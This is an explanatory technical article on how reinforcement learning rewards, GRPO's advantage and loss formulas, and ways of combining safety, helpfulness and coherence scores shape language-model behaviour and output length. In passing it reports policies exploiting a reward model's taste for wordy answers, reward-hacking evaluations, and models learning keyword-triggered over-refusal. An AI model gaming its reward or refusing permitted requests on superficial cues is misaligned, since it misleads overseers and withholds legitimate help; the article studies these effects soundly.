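# Reward design and output length in language models trained by reinforcement learning

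## How reinforcement learning turns a reward into model behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system produces some behaviour, a scoring rule gives that behaviour a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to predict text from huge collections of writing. The method has made models better at following instructions, avoiding toxic replies and solving problems in mathematics and programming. It also changes how much they write. Some developers intend this and reward brevity directly. In other cases, the way the training works makes outputs longer or shorter even though the reward includes nothing about length.

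### Tokens, the policy and its starting point

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the text produced so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The process stops when the model draws a special end token or the response reaches its token limit (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). Because the draws are random, two samples from the same prompt will usually differ.

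In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response ends when the policy samples the end token, so the policy's probabilities determine the response's length in tokens in the same way as its wording. Length can be very sensitive to these probabilities. In a simplified case where the end token has a probability of 1 in 500 (0.2%) at every position, responses would average 500 tokens. Raising that probability to 1 in 400 (0.25%) would cut the average by a fifth, to 400. Real models put most of the end token's probability at natural stopping points, so length also depends on how much material comes before one.

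Reinforcement learning rarely starts from a model trained only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of such a model continuing a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer the question instead. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the response tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, describes the order that became standard, in which developers fine-tune the text predictor on demonstrations by human labellers, train a reward model, and then run reinforcement learning against it.

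Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of responses from an outside source, while reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of responses the policy itself produced. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from whatever habits of tone, format and length the policy learned in earlier training.

### Where the reward comes from

In most training runs, the reward comes from a reward model, an automatic check, or a second language model acting as judge. A run may combine several of these. Each component of the total score is called a reward term.

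A reward model is a trained model that scores responses in place of a human rater. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

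Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. If the first response scores one point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. A reward model can therefore rank responses without its scores having any absolute meaning, and it can learn to reward any feature that correlated with the raters' choices.

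A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The best-known example is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it directly from a raw text predictor, without supervised fine-tuning. A correct answer earned 1 and any other answer 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A further term in the reward checked the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such checks leave little room for subjective judgement, but they are possible only for tasks with an answer that a program can test.

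For advice, essays or explanations, developers can prompt another language model to grade the responses, so the wording of that prompt helps determine the reward. A judge prompt in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) instructs the judge to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidate answers, and then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. A widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the judge to ignore length, but length may still influence the grade. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, had GPT-4 grade several trained models and suspected that it had overrated the wordiest of them. Judging also takes a lot of computation during training, because every prompt produces several responses and each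 of them needs a grade.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. If the policy wanders far from that text, it can reach responses that score well and read badly. The common safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

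$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average reward, $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. For a single sampled token the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose the frozen copy gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the current policy gives it 0.5. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the deduction is about 0.07. A token that has become less likely contributes a negative amount, but over many samples the average cannot fall below zero.

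InstructGPT's developers applied a penalty of this kind to each token to limit over-optimisation of their reward model. The case for the penalty is weaker with verifiable rewards, because a check on a maths answer stays accurate however unusual the surrounding text becomes. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for that reason, which also saved the memory and computation that the frozen copy needs. Lambert reports that many reasoning projects have done the same. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy's responses close to their original length.

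### From PPO to GRPO

InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses, scores them and, for each token, compares the outcome with what was expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the remaining reward from each point in the response. The difference between outcome and prediction is called the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far a single batch of samples can move the policy. The value model is the weak point because it takes up memory and has to predict the final score from a partial response, which gets harder when a model reasons at length and later revises what it wrote.

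Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced, removes the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares GRPO with PPO on a mathematics benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's parameters was at its usual default, but nearly matched it after tuning. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows over a response, and DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this limits length. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. In their long training runs, the researchers also periodically replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy, which let the model drift further from its starting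 point than a fixed reference would have.

### One GRPO step

A step begins with a prompt and a group of $G$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$, sampled from the policy as it stands. A group may be small: Li and colleagues used four responses per prompt. Each response receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

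$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model attempts a maths problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether or not the token helped earn the reward. If the first attempt contained a clumsy detour but still reached the right answer, the tokens in the detour also get +1.

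The update itself works with a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$: the probability that the changing policy gives to token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability that token had when the response was sampled. Each token contributes the term

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group:

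$$J=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of $J_{i,t}$ over all tokens of response $i$, and $|o_i|$ is that response's length in tokens; dividing by it affects length in its own right. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.30 and sits in a response with advantage +1 gains probability until it reaches 0.36. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the push stops. In a response with advantage −1 the same token loses probability until it reaches 0.24. Clipping applies only to movement in the intended direction, so if updates for other responses have pushed the token the wrong way, it still gets the full correction. All ratios equal 1 at the start, which means that clipping matters only when developers take several update steps on one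 batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice.

Because advantages are relative to the group, the same reward can lead to quite different updates. If only the first attempt had been correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 would have given advantages of about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If a reward model instead gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the advantages are roughly +1.26, −0.63, −1.26 and +0.63. The answer that scored 0.6 becomes less likely, even though that may be a good score. It would have become more likely in a group whose average was below 0.6.

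### How a trait spreads

These formulas imply that a trait becomes more common when the responses that have it score above their group's average, and less common when they score below it. The trait can be anything that varies between samples, such as a polite opening, a bulleted list, a refusal, or a habit of checking the arithmetic. It can spread without causing the higher scores, as long as it appears more often in the responses that receive them.

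Length is such a trait. Give the four attempts at the maths problem the following lengths:

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 600 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 800 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 400 | 1 | +1 |

The rewarded attempts average 300 tokens and the whole group averages 500. Training on this group therefore shifts the policy towards shorter responses, even though the reward has no length term.

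Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by $1+\eta A_i$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Average length then changes by $\eta$ times the average of advantage multiplied by length, which is the covariance between the two. Here that average is (200 − 600 − 800 + 400)/4 = −200, so with $\eta$ at 0.1, average length falls from 500 tokens to 480. Actual training follows this only roughly, because all responses share the same network weights and changing the probability of one also affects the others.

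A single group is weak evidence that length affects reward, because the two short attempts may have been right by luck and the next prompt may favour long ones. Over thousands of prompts, these accidents largely cancel, leaving any steady association between length and reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, longer responses evidently tended to earn more reward, unlike in the example. Guo and colleagues report that its average response length rose steadily during training, with reasoning that ran to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while the reward covered only correctness and format. They attribute the growth to the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time, which included checking its own work and trying alternative approaches.

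Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common only if some of the model's samples already have it. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that never samples a correct answer gets no reward signal to improve on. They also tested the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 maths questions and found that it produced remarks such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. The trained model made these remarks more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate, so a trait becoming more common is poor evidence that it was useful.

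But if all four attempts are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then changes the policy only through the KL penalty, if there is one. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO, excluded such groups by collecting samples with nonzero advantages until it had a full batch.

This matters when a reward has several terms. For example, four refusals of a dangerous request might all get full marks for safety, while a minor style term adds 0.02 to two of them. The totals are 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, as in the maths example. The safety term has no effect on the advantages because it is the same for all four refusals, and the 0.02 difference in style produces a full-strength update. If the two higher-scoring refusals are also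 the shorter ones, the update favours shorter refusals.

### Reasoning, answers and the sources of length change

Many current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The prompt template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. Figures for response length may cover the reasoning, the answer or both, and one part can get longer while the other gets shorter. If a model goes from 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer to 300 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, its total output falls by 500 tokens, but a user who sees only the answer has twice as much to read. Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, the algorithm applies the resulting advantage to every token of the reasoning too.

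Length can change for three reasons, and a single training run may involve all of them.

- **The content of the reward.** Longer or shorter responses may score better on what the reward measures. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe growth of this kind under both main types of reward: policies exploit a reward model's taste for wordy answers, and under verifiable rewards they produce ever longer reasoning for small gains in the chance of a correct result.
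- **The loss formula.** The division by response length in standard GRPO gives the tokens of short and long responses different weights, whatever the reward contains.
- **Explicit length terms.** Developers may add a reward term that penalises, targets or encourages a certain length.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training although its reward had no length term, so the growth must have come from what the reward measured, the loss formula or both. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may account for part of the growth, which others had read as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Rising length alone fits either explanation, so telling them apart takes a second run with the same reward and a different formula.

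## How rewards for safety, helpfulness and coherence are combined

Developers usually score safety, helpfulness and coherence separately. The safety score penalizes harmful help, the helpfulness score rewards meeting the user's need, and the coherence score measures whether the parts of a response fit together, for instance whether the answer follows from the reasoning before it. GRPO gives each response only one advantage, so the scores must be combined at some point. The method of combining them determines which response gets the higher advantage when one is safer and another is more helpful. It can also change response length, because a terse refusal and a full answer differ in both length and scores.

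### Sums, products and gates

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_nr_n$$

Each $r$ is a reward term and each $w$ is a weight that the developers choose. When the terms are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With both weights set to 1, a response that scores 0.1 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness totals 1.1, which is higher than the 1.0 total for a response that scores 0.5 on both.

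Multiplying the terms reverses that order, since 0.1 × 1.0 is 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A product makes it hard to compensate for a very low score. But it treats both terms alike, which is awkward for safety because a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 gets the same reward, 0, as a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0. Developers can soften this effect by setting a minimum above 0 for one factor. If a coherence factor runs from 0.5 to 1, incoherence can reduce a response's reward by at most half.

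A gate sets the total reward to zero when a condition fails. If the condition is a safety score of at least 0.95, a response that scores 0.94 gets zero however helpful it is. The drawback is that the gate ignores how badly a response fails. Responses with safety scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both get zero, so the update does not favour the milder failure. GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt if every response in the group fails, and the gate has no effect if they all pass.

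### One group under four rules

Suppose a model answers one prompt four times. Two answers are fully safe and two score slightly lower for safety. In each pair, one answer is helpful and the other is not. The last four columns give the GRPO advantages under different rules, with equal weights and a safety threshold of 0.95 for the gates.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product | Gate on the total | Gate on helpfulness only |
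|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, unhelpful | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.82 | −0.96 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Safe, helpful | 1.0 | 0.8 | +1.15 | +1.13 | +1.35 | +1.63 |
| Less safe, helpful | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.82 | +0.86 | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Less safe, unhelpful | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1.03 | −0.96 | −0.82 |

When the scores are summed, the totals are 1.2, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. Training on this group makes the less safe but helpful answer more likely and the fully safe but unhelpful one less likely, even though the two terms have equal weights, because their helpfulness scores differ by 0.6 and their safety scores by only 0.1. A term's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. For the safe but unhelpful answer to score higher than the less safe but helpful one, the weight on safety would have to be more than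 six times the weight on helpfulness.

Using a product hardly changes the result, because multiplying by 0.9 gives nearly the same value as multiplying by 1.0. A very low safety score would reduce the product sharply, but this group has none.

The gate on the total changes the totals to 1.2, 1.8, 0 and 0, so training makes both safe answers more likely and both less safe ones less likely. The last column shows a narrower gate, which cancels only the credit for helpfulness when safety falls short. The totals become 1.2, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The total for the safe but unhelpful answer equals the mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The effects of both gates depend heavily on the threshold. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.95, all four answers would pass and the advantages would be the same as for the plain sum.

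The right outcome depends on why the safety score is 0.9. If the judge deducted 0.1 for a missing disclaimer, it is reasonable for the sum to give the helpful answer a higher reward. If the judge deducted 0.1 because the answer contains a usable fragment of dangerous instructions, the sum trains the model in the wrong direction, and the gate works as its designers intended.

### Safety as a gate and coherence as a discount

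In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) use both devices in one formula to train a model that generates counsellors' replies. They trained it on about 203 hours of video of counselling sessions with 154 qualified counsellors. The model writes a description of the client's state, then a counselling principle and a planned action, and finally the reply.

The first part of the reward concerns the reply:

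$$r_{\text{outcome}} = r_{\text{safety}}\,(\lambda_1 r_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{content}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{distinct}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{empathy}})$$

The terms in brackets form a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. They measure whether the output has the required structure, how closely the reply resembles the real counsellor's, how varied its wording is, and whether its empathy matches the counsellor's. This sum is multiplied by a safety term of either 1 or 0, so a reply that fails on safety gets no credit for the other qualities. One judge reads the conversation and decides whether it calls for no special action, an assessment of the risk of suicide or self-harm, or immediate support. Another judge then checks that the reply provides what the situation requires and contains nothing harmful. A curt, evasive reply to a client at risk would therefore fail even if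 it contained no dangerous advice, whereas saying very little is the easiest way to pass many safety checks.

The second part measures coherence. A judge rates whether the plan fits the client's state and whether the reply carries out the plan, with possible scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Zheng and colleagues use the lower of the two ratings rather than their average. A perfect plan that the reply ignores would average 0.5, but the lower rating is 0. The final reward is

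$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{outcome}}\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{consistency}}]$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the floor. Take $\alpha$ = 0.5 and a reply with an outcome reward of 0.8. With full consistency it keeps the whole 0.8. If the weaker rating is 0.3, the factor in brackets is 0.65 and the reward falls to 0.52. With no consistency at all it is 0.4. An unsafe reply gets 0 in every case. The researchers chose a discount over a bonus because a bonus could reward a reply that follows its plan faithfully but is poor in other ways.

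Supervised fine-tuning left about 40% of the model's outputs inconsistent, and GRPO with the outcome reward alone barely changed that. Adding the coherence term cut the rate from 43% to 12%. Since the outcome reward already includes the safety gate, this comparison tests the discount and not the gate. The researchers also note that agreement among the written steps does not prove that the written reasoning produced the reply. A model could learn to write plans that match replies it would have given anyway.

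### When the safety score stops varying

A safety term can lose its influence during training even if its weight stays the same. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked reasoning models through safety training. In the first 40 steps, reward and over-refusal both rose quickly, and the models' safety came to depend more on the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was close to its maximum but over-refusal kept rising, apparently because sensitive words alone now triggered refusals. After about step 100, the rewards levelled off near 1.0 and the updates became much weaker.

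By that last phase, nearly every response earns the maximum reward, so GRPO has little difference in reward to learn from. The model has learned to refuse based on superficial cues, and the safety reward cannot correct this because, on a harmful prompt, a refusal triggered by a keyword gets the same score as one based on understanding the request.

To add the missing variation, the researchers identify the words that most affect a model's refusals, have GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the same words, and mix these into the training prompts. Reflexively refusing one of these requests lowers the helpfulness score. The researchers also add a separate loss that trains the model to give the same safe response when it cannot attend to the template. This loss has its own gate, which restricts it to responses whose safety score exceeds a strict threshold. Without the gate, the model could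 learn to reproduce an unsafe response more reliably. Another rule scales the loss down when it grows too large relative to the main reinforcement learning loss.

In tests on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the method lowered over-refusal by more than 58%. Removing the template made models less safe, and the method reduced that decline in safety by up to 72%. Because the new prompts and the new loss function were introduced together, these figures do not separate the effect of the gate from the effect of better data.

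### Four scores with equal weights

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the plain sum directly in safety training. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke harmful or rude output. They collected 7,000 such prompts, using 6,000 for training and 1,000 for evaluation. A small reward model scored each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and the four scores counted equally. Summing and averaging the scores are equivalent under GRPO, because dividing every reward by four leaves the advantages unchanged. They used groups of four responses and no KL penalty.

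The researchers report that all four scores rose at all three sizes. For the smallest model the changes were as follows.

| Score | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.48 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.61 | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| Actionability | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
| Safety | 0.42 | 0.70 | +0.28 |

The safety score improved the most here, whereas in the example with four answers the safety scores differed little. The untrained model often gave unsafe responses to these prompts, so its safety score had more room to improve than its other scores.

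The study also reports an average of 0.54 for the untrained model, but the four scores in that model's row average 0.51. The trained model averages 0.65, so the overall gain is 0.14 instead of the reported 0.12. The researchers also describe the training inconsistently, giving about three passes over the prompts and a few thousand updates in one place, and about two passes and 12,000 gradient steps in another.

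A more serious weakness is that Li and colleagues used the same reward model to train the policies, choose the final version of each by average score, and evaluate them. On held-out examples, the reward model's predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the human-derived ratings, which is a respectable fit for ordinary responses. But the reported scores would also have risen if the policies had learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Evaluation by an independent judge or human raters could have distinguished this from real improvement.

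The results table does not report response length, so it is unclear whether the safer models also wrote shorter replies. A short, polite refusal might score well on politeness and safety, while a longer one that offers an alternative might score better on meaningfulness and actionability. The baseline was the untrained model, so the study does not show whether a gate or a heavier weight on safety would have worked better than equal weights.

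In GRPO, advantages depend on the distances between rewards as well as on their order. Li and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they defend their imperfect reward model by arguing that training still pushes the policy in a helpful direction if the model ranks responses correctly. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6, so training should make the middle response more likely. A reward model that scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 ranks them correctly, but the mean is now 0.4, so training makes the middle response less likely.

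### Normalising each term separately

In the example with four answers, helpfulness dominated because GRPO added the raw scores before normalising them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reverse the order of these steps. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, first normalises each term within the group and then adds the results:

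$$A_i = w_1\frac{r_{1,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_1)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n\frac{r_{n,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_n)}$$

A second normalisation, over all the responses in the training batch, keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more reward terms. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

The paper's main example compares two groups, each with two responses to a prompt, using two reward terms that are each 0 or 1. In both groups the first response satisfies neither term. The second response satisfies one term in the first group and both in the second, so the totals are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. (The paper prints ±0.71 because it calculates the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator instead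 of n.) GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first group but −2 and +2 in the second. Normalising over the batch divides both groups' advantages by the same number, so the response that satisfies both terms still gets the larger advantage.

In the earlier example, GDPO turns the four answers' safety scores into +1, +1, −1, −1 and their helpfulness scores into −1, +1, +1, −1. The sums are 0, +2, 0 and −2. The safe but unhelpful answer and the less safe but helpful one now score equally, so any extra weight on safety ranks the safe one higher. Under the plain sum, this required a safety weight more than six times as large.

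This equal treatment can also amplify noise. GDPO scales up a safety difference of 0.1 to count as much as a helpfulness difference of 0.6, even if the 0.1 is only noise in the judge's scores. GDPO also doesn't help with the four fully safe refusals that differ only by a tiny style bonus, because the style term still produces a full-sized advantage.

One example in Liu and colleagues' paper is wrong. They describe three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero, and they state that GDPO's would not be. But after normalisation each response's two scores are equal and opposite, so with equal weights GDPO's advantages are zero too. Unequal weights would separate the responses under both methods.

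The experiments covered three kinds of task.

- **Tool calling.** A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 4,000 examples to call external tools in a prescribed format. Correctness scored from −3 to 3 and format 0 or 1. Across five runs, the median run with GDPO reached higher scores on both terms than with GRPO. A variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation matched the gains in correctness but never learned the format reliably.
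- **Mathematics.** The reward combined accuracy with a limit on the length of the reasoning. Under GRPO the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while under GDPO it kept rising. On AIME problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. More of its responses also stayed short.
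- **Programming.** The reward had three terms, for passing tests, keeping within a length limit and avoiding bugs, and GDPO again did better overall.

In these experiments, GDPO both raised accuracy and kept responses short, so at least part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and brevity came from the way GRPO added the rewards together. None of the three tasks had a safety term, so the claim that GDPO would help balance safety against helpfulness is still an inference from the arithmetic.

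Normalisation also does not solve the problem that some terms are easier to satisfy than others. A model can meet a length limit by stopping early, which is easier than answering correctly. Liu and colleagues found that models often pursue the easier objective, and that giving the harder one a much larger weight may not prevent this. Giving credit for the easier term only when the harder one reaches a threshold worked better. This is the narrower gate from the table, applied to length and accuracy. Adjusting the weights then also had more predictable effects.

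This method suits safety less well. For many prompts, safety is the more important term but also the easier one to satisfy, because a refusal is enough. Making the helpfulness reward conditional on safety preserves that priority, but a model that refuses everything still passes the safety condition every time, and only the helpfulness term rewards it for doing more.

### Measuring what makes a trait more common

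A developer who notices a change in the model's behaviour will want to know which reward term caused it. With a plain sum, the effect on length can be divided between the terms. Suppose the four answers in the table have no chain of thought and are 50, 300, 350 and 100 tokens long, in the order of the rows, for an average of 200. Neither the plain sum nor the gated total includes a term for length. With the same step size as in the earlier maths example ($\eta$ = 0.1), the plain sum still raises the average to about 212 tokens. Helpfulness adds 12.3 tokens, because the helpful answers are long, and safety subtracts 0.4. With the gate on the total, the average doesn't change, because the gains of the safe answers and the losses of the less safe ones cancel out.

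*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, developed the framework with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the researchers tested it empirically on several training pipelines and models. They focus mainly on misaligned traits. Debates about why these traits spread have mostly relied on qualitative arguments, and measuring the pressures would give researchers a common way to test them. It would also help developers change the part of training that causes a problem, instead of adding a penalty for its symptoms.

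### Rewarding good traits on a few prompts

Developers can score some prompts for mathematics, others for programming and a few for honesty, instead of combining all their rewards on every prompt. An honesty score on one prompt then does not have to outweigh a correctness score on another. All the rewards still change the same model's weights, so what the model learns from one kind of prompt can affect its behaviour on the rest.

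In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far such effects reach. They wrote realistic conversations that put a model under pressure to drop a good trait, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or concern for human welfare. One conversation might test whether the model admits that a scientific conclusion is uncertain instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning data and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training computation but no trait data.

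The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and health, among other subjects. The evaluations came from outside the trait data and used different tasks and grading methods. In a stricter test of transfer, the trait data came only from conversations about health, and the model still improved on evaluations of deception and reward hacking. In another, the researchers left health and science out of the trait data, and the model still improved on health evaluations that physicians helped design.

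The good behaviour was also harder to undo. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona lowered the trait-trained model's performance less than the baseline's, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked about equally well on both. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model kept far more of its good behaviour on subjects other than health, but the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning. Some of the resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, and Jagadeesh and colleagues call for further work to separate its effect from that of trait training.

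An outside replication suggests that the effect depends on the model and the data. OpenAI's training data and environments are not public, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own from open models and synthetic conversations. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO, using 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The model improved on general alignment benchmarks and on trait evaluations in subjects it had not trained on, and it resisted harmful personas better. The effects were much weaker in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these two models much, and that newer models have less room to improve on the benchmarks.

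## How GRPO's loss formula changes response length

Standard GRPO divides the summed token losses of each response by that response's length, so each token in a longer response counts for less. Other forms of this step, called loss normalisation, divide by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a constant. Response lengths in this section include both the reasoning and the final answer.

### What dividing by length does

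At the start of an update, when the probability ratios are still 1, GRPO weights each token of response $i$ by $A_i/|o_i|$, the response's advantage divided by its length. It also multiplies each weight by $1/G$, which is the same for the whole group.

In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. For a correct answer with an advantage of +1, the weights are the same size but positive. The last column of the table gives the weights when the divisor is a constant 1,000 instead of the answer's length.

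| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Long, correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Short, wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Long, wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Per token, GRPO reinforces the short correct answer ten times as strongly as the long one and discourages the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as the long one. Over time, this should make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

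Suppose the model produces each of the four responses a quarter of the time, and a weight of 0.01 per token changes a response's probability by 10%. After one GRPO update, the probabilities, in row order, are 27.5%, 25.25%, 22.5% and 24.75%. The average length of correct answers falls from 550 tokens to 531, and the average length of wrong answers rises from 550 to 571. With the constant divisor, both averages stay at 550.

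The average over all four responses also stays at 550 under GRPO, because the two shifts cancel. Advantages sum to zero within each group, so the shifts cancel whatever the share of correct answers, provided that correct and wrong answers start with the same mix of lengths. The formula alone should therefore widen the length gap between correct and wrong answers. The overall average changes only if something prevents the shifts from cancelling, such as clipping or an initial difference in length between correct and wrong answers.

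The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a 40-token refusal and a 400-token refusal with an explanation both have an advantage of +1, each token in the short refusal gets ten times the weight of each token in the long one. The experiments on loss normalisation described here used mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so any effect on refusals is an inference from the formula.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025 in their study of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training method. They started from the quantity that reinforcement learning is supposed to maximise, the expected reward, and derived its gradient, the direction in which the model's weights should move. For a response with reward $r$ in a group with mean reward $\bar r$, the contribution is

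$$\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} (r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(o_t)$$

The expression sums over tokens without dividing by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions from GRPO's loss. Its code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response length. The choice of constant affects only the overall size of the updates.

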